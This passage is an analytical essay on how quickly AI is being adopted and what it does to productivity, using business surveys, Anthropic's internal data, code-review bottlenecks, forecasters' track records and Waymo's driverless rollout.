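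Businesses have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. McCrory (2026), Anthropic's head of economics, reports in *Where Is the AI Jobs Apocalypse?* that one in five American companies uses AI in at least one part of its business, and two in five do in the information sector. These figures count a firm where one accountant consults a chatbot the same as a firm that has reorganised around AI. McCrory adds that AI does not systematically handle all the tasks of any job. The share of work tasks that AI assisted with was much lower, at 5.7% by the end of 2025, according to a figure quoted by Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

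Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) compares actual use with what AI could do in theory. It relies on an earlier rating by Eloundou and colleagues, who scored a task 1 if a language model alone could double the speed of the work, 0.5 if the model would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. TechInformed reports that, by this rating, language models could help with 94% of tasks in computing and mathematics, but Claude covered only 33%. The comparison exaggerates the gap because it leaves out people who use other companies' models and gives less weight to uses in which Claude only assists.

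Anthropic suggests several reasons for the rest of the gap, including the limits of the models, legal restrictions, the need for special software and the time people take to check results. One task with the top rating is authorising repeat prescriptions. A model could prepare the paperwork in seconds, but it has no legal authority to approve the drug. In *The Quiet Displacement*, Bohnsack warns against treating the whole gap as slow adoption, since some firms may have good reasons not to trust the output. If so, part of the gap would remain until models improved, even if firms had more time to adopt them.

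The context that matters includes the software around the model. In its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic rated from 1 to 5 how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation. Sessions in Claude Code, its tool for programmers, scored 0.37 points higher than ordinary chats. A blog post typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in a chat but only one instruction in Claude Code. Most of the difference remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model. People who choose Claude Code may be more willing to delegate, but the result suggests that users could get more independent work out of existing models.

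Access to a firm's own information may also limit how it uses AI. In its first study of business use, published in 2025, Anthropic found that companies supplied much longer inputs for more complex work. It inferred that access to the right information might limit complex uses more than the models' abilities did. A firm whose knowledge is scattered across old databases and employees' heads would have to collect it first. Anthropic's inference is plausible, but the longer inputs don't prove it. Summarising a 300-page contract needs a long input whether or not missing information is holding other firms back. The evidence would be stronger if firms began using AI for more complex work after organising their records.

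Practice seems to help a little. People who have used Claude for longer succeed about four percentage points more often than newcomers on similar tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. Some of that gap may exist because early users differ from later ones. Even if practice explains the whole gap, the effect is small compared with the progress of the models.

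### What people pay for AI

Revenue is the best evidence that adoption can be fast. By July 2026 the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a rate of $100 billion a year, according to Todd. Superforecasters had expected it to reach $90 billion by the end of the year. Companies wouldn't pay this much if they had to spend ten years reorganising before they could use the tools.

But $100 billion is less than 0.1% of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion. Even if customers valued AI at five times what they paid for it, the total would be only about 0.4%. A business can therefore grow extremely fast without visibly affecting the world economy.

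Revenue is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. It leaves out the benefit to people who use free versions, and it includes payments from start-ups that are spending investors' money and may never make a profit. Demand has fallen short of some expectations. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quotes an October TechCrunch report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections.

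### Effects on productivity and jobs

The most precise study of workers comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to official records of everyone's pay and hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) covers 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that chatbots might be expected to affect, using surveys from late 2023 and 2024. Users saved about 3% of their working time on average. The study found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and its estimates rule out an average effect larger than 1%.

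In a 37-hour week, 3% is a little over an hour. The Danish records don't show what people did with that hour. They might have done more work, taken more care over the same work or taken longer breaks. The study therefore shows that chatbots had not changed pay or hours, which doesn't mean they were useless. It also came too early to cover AI agents that can work for hours without help.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported that it had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. These reported and expected effects are opinions, which could be wrong. The programmers in METR's study badly misjudged how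 AI had affected their own speed.

Anthropic first estimated that widespread use of AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth across the American economy. In its January 2026 Economic Index report, it used a sample of Claude's work from November 2025 to correct the estimate for failures. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, the correction reduced the estimate by about half.

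| Assumption | Added growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Claude succeeds at every task | 1.8 |
| Claude fails as often as it did in the sample | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Claude fails that often, and tasks it can't speed up hold back the rest of each job | 0.6 to 0.8 |

Over ten years, 1.8 percentage points a year would make the economy about 20% more productive, and 0.7 points about 7%. Failures and weak links each remove a substantial part of the gain. The reduction for failures should shrink as models improve, but the current estimate may be too low, because Claude itself judged whether it had succeeded, and AI judges were far too generous in the Remote Labor Index.

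The amount of AI work has grown much faster than any of these benefits. McCrory estimates that AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year in both 2024 and 2025, which is more than a 441-fold increase over the two years. If AI had been worth just 0.1% of American output at the end of 2023, and its value had grown as fast as its quantity, it would have been worth at least 44% by the end of 2025. Its actual value was far lower, so each additional unit of AI work must have been worth far less than the ones before it.

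AI can also bring benefits that employment figures don't show. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would replace radiologists within about five years, but demand for them has grown. In an interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), Hinton explained that he had based his idea of the profession on a former student who only read scans and never talked to patients, and that he had overlooked how demand for scans could grow. If AI halves the time a radiologist spends on each scan and hospitals then order twice as many, patients get twice as many scans but hospitals need just as many radiologists.

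The effects are much larger inside Anthropic. From the end of 2025 to the middle of 2026, code changes per engineer rose 5.1-fold and contracts per legal worker rose 3.1-fold, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*. Deals per salesperson rose only 1.7-fold, perhaps because a sale depends on the customer reading the contract and finding the money. Even that increase may be due more to demand for Claude than to Claude's help with sales.

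*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) concludes that human attention is now the bottleneck. By August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even staff in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. In interactive sessions, Claude spends about 80% of the time waiting for a person to respond. If nothing else changed, an infinitely fast Claude would make these sessions only 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as fast. Employees can avoid this limit by running several sessions at once or letting Claude make more decisions itself, and they are building tools to monitor its work.

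Anthropic has also shifted its technical hiring away from junior staff, who made up 27% of new technical employees in early 2025 and 9% by mid-2026. If other companies do the same, they could face the shortage of experienced reviewers that Catalini and colleagues warned about.

### More code without more use

If context limits the usefulness of software, the effect should be clear in the software industry, because AI has made code much easier to write. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), the source of the GitHub study described earlier, also examines four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose moderately, but people's total use of apps did not rise.

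The gains shrank at every step on the way there. Autocomplete tools and two generations of AI agents together raised the number of code changes by 180%. According to Demirer and colleagues, the number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy. In Jones and Tonetti's formula for infinite productivity, a σ of 0.25 gives an exponent of 1/3. If AI's part of the work accounted for half of all costs, unlimited AI effort would raise output by a factor of

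(1 / (1 − 0.5))^(1/3) ≈ 1.26.

Records from inside companies follow the same pattern. After adopting AI agents, the firms that Chen and Stratton studied produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more proposed changes. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that the firms' rate of finishing planned tasks and features did not change significantly, nor did the size or complexity of those tasks. So the extra code probably did not go into bigger features. The average time from proposing a change to merging it rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*.

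These numbers imply a growing queue. In a steady process, the number of items waiting equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by how long each one waits. With 23% more changes each waiting 49% longer, the queue is

1.23 × 1.49 ≈ 1.83

times as long as before. Firms assigned 14% more of their staff to reviewing, which was not enough to keep up. AI agents wrote 23.3% of review comments by March 2026, so firms had begun to automate this bottleneck but had a long way to go.

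CircleCI, whose software tests new code automatically, found something similar in 28 million test runs. O'Reilly reports that activity rose by 59%, but the median team added 7% less code to its main version, from which it releases products. A minority of very active teams may account for much of the 59% rise, because that figure is not a median.

Total use of apps may be a poor measure of their value, however. People have only so many hours to spend on their phones. If somebody replaces a clumsy budgeting app with a better one, total use stays the same or falls, because the better app takes less time. Demand limits the time people spend using software much more strictly than it limits the value they get from that time.

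App marketplaces also leave out programs that people write for themselves. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes a physicist who supervised an AI agent as it wrote scientific software. The program passed its numerical tests, but it took the physicist's expert knowledge to notice that one of its calculations was physically invalid. A tool like this might be valuable to a few dozen scientists and never appear in an app store. Nobody has counted how many such programs exist or how often they replace something people would otherwise have bought.

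These studies don't establish an upper limit on the usefulness of software, because most of the missing output is waiting for review, testing or users, and firms can automate at least the review and testing.

### What forecasters got right

If context limits usefulness more than capability, we would expect people who forecast both to have been too optimistic about usefulness. The record is more mixed. The table's forecasts come from Todd and from *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo about a scenario he published in August 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

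| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem around 2054 | Median of more than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one in September 2026 |
| AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | Most members of a forecasting panel | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
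| Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots in 2026 | Kokotajlo, 2021 | More than a billion |
| AI does not noticeably raise GDP by 2026 | Kokotajlo, 2021 | Correct |
| New factories relieve the chip shortage in 2024 | Kokotajlo, 2021 | The shortage got worse |
| AI propaganda helps to split the internet into separate political camps | Kokotajlo, 2021 | Mostly didn't happen |

Forecasters underestimated both what AI could do and how quickly people would start using and paying for it. Their errors about mathematics were by far the largest. They did best on the economy as a whole, where Todd and most others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. GDP growth is close to its recent average in most years, so that forecast was easy to get right and is little evidence that the same people could predict when a large effect will arrive.

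Narayanan and Kapoor called Kokotajlo's technical predictions eerily accurate but thought his predictions about society pointed in the wrong direction overall. Their criticism of the social predictions is fair for propaganda but too harsh for the rest, because he was right about GDP and predicted too few users. Collier suggested that Kokotajlo had underestimated how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo accepted this for chip factories but not in general, since he had also predicted, for example, that there would be no self-driving cars.

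*AI 2027*, the later scenario he co-wrote, predicted faster measured progress than occurred, but slower sales growth. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's authors, found that progress on their quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted, an estimate they later raised to 75%. The scenario put the leading AI company's sales at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's were about $65 billion.

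Forecasts for a single year have been more accurate. In a survey about 2025 that Epoch AI scored, the median forecast for the best result on the FrontierMath test was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. But the forecasters underestimated AI's performance on hacking exercises by 20 percentage points. Small errors in the assumed rate of progress matter much more over ten years than over one.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. According to Fortune (2026), he had softened this prediction a year later and was talking about the Jevons paradox, in which making something more efficient increases demand for it, as with Hinton's scans. His original forecast runs until 2030. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, argues that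 the people who expected rapid progress were right, which makes the lack of disruption more puzzling. The lack of disruption is less puzzling if AI assists with only around a twentieth of work.

### Driverless cars

Self-driving cars have a longer record than chatbots, and they depend on both the physical world and the law. In October 2005 a car built at Stanford University won a 132-mile race that DARPA, the US military's research agency, organised across the Nevada desert. No car had driven more than eight miles in the previous year's contest. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, started Google's self-driving project in 2009, and it later became the company Waymo.

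Waymo opened a driverless service to the general public near Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. Regulation explains very little of the fifteen years between the 2005 desert course and that opening, because Arizona had worked hard to attract self-driving companies. The course had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, and a car that could finish it was nowhere near ready for a city. Measuring adoption from 2005 therefore counts years spent improving the cars' capability as slow adoption.

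California's rules were stricter. Waymo's employees began riding without a driver in San Francisco in March 2022, and in August 2023 state regulators allowed the company to charge the public for such rides at any hour. The rules can therefore explain at most about 17 months of delay, and probably less, since Waymo was still testing and improving its cars.

Since then the service has grown steadily, from about 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025 to more than half a million in November 2026. Each new city needs cars, depots, charging equipment and local testing. Better software might reduce the testing, but someone still has to build and clean the cars.

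Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers. These are still too few miles to judge much about deaths. American driving leads to about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so one would expect only about three in 270 million.

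On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It then suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but its cars kept operating on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, and according to Carscoops it did not yet have a fix for one of them.

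The ban was a rule, but regulators imposed it because the cars had failed at something human drivers can do. A human driver who sees patrol cars blocking the road understands that something is wrong ahead, even if the exact situation is new. Waymo also took its cars off freeways in states that had not ordered it to, so repealing California's ban would not by itself have put them back. If regulators kept the ban after Waymo had fixed the problem, any further delay would be due to the rule.

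A ban could also cause more deaths than it prevents. If Waymo's cars were as much safer than human drivers on freeways as they are elsewhere, keeping them off freeways would lead to more injuries. But Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of its 270 million miles come from ordinary streets, where crashes happen at lower speeds and have different causes.

Most of the delay in this case came from the software's limited capability, a much smaller part from rules, and the rest from the time it takes to expand a physical business. No permanent limit has appeared. This is partly consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safety slows the use of AI in the real world, but better software could remove the most important barrier, and eventually did on city streets.

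### Why a delay and a ceiling look alike at first

National productivity figures are too erratic to settle the matter soon. Suppose that growth varies randomly from year to year with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The average over n years then has a standard error of 1/√n points. For an increase of 0.7 points a year, the middle of Anthropic's lowest range, to stand out by two standard errors, n would have to be

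(2 / 0.7)² ≈ 8 years.

An increase of 1.8 points would stand out in less than two years. The calculation assumes that we know exactly what growth would have been without AI, which is optimistic, because productivity also depends on interest rates, trade, energy prices and how many low-paid workers lose their jobs in a recession. Firms investing in reorganisation can also look less productive for a while, as the J-curve predicts.

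Even perfect measurements would not distinguish a delay from a ceiling in the early years. Suppose AI's total contribution to output after t years follows an S-shaped curve,

G = M / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))),

where M is the eventual gain, m is the year in which half of it has arrived and k is the speed of adoption. In the first case below, AI eventually raises output by 30% but firms take decades to adopt it (m = 15, k = 0.28). In the other, firms adopt it quickly but it can never add more than 2% (m = 3, k = 0.7).

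| Years since the start | Slow adoption, 30% eventual gain | Fast adoption, 2% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 6 | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| 15 | 15% | 2.0% |

After three years the two are identical, and after six they differ by less than half a per cent of output, a gap that later revisions to official statistics could easily reverse. ChatGPT is only four years old, and AI agents that can work for hours are much newer.

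The most advanced users provide an earlier clue, because they have already been through much of the delay. If a ceiling were close, their gains should be levelling off even as they receive better models. At Anthropic, output per person was still rising quickly in mid-2026, although attention had become scarce. But Anthropic's staff are unusually skilled, they can change the software to suit themselves, and much of what they produce is code. A hospital, builder or court that had used AI as intensively for several years would be much better evidence, but none has yet done so.
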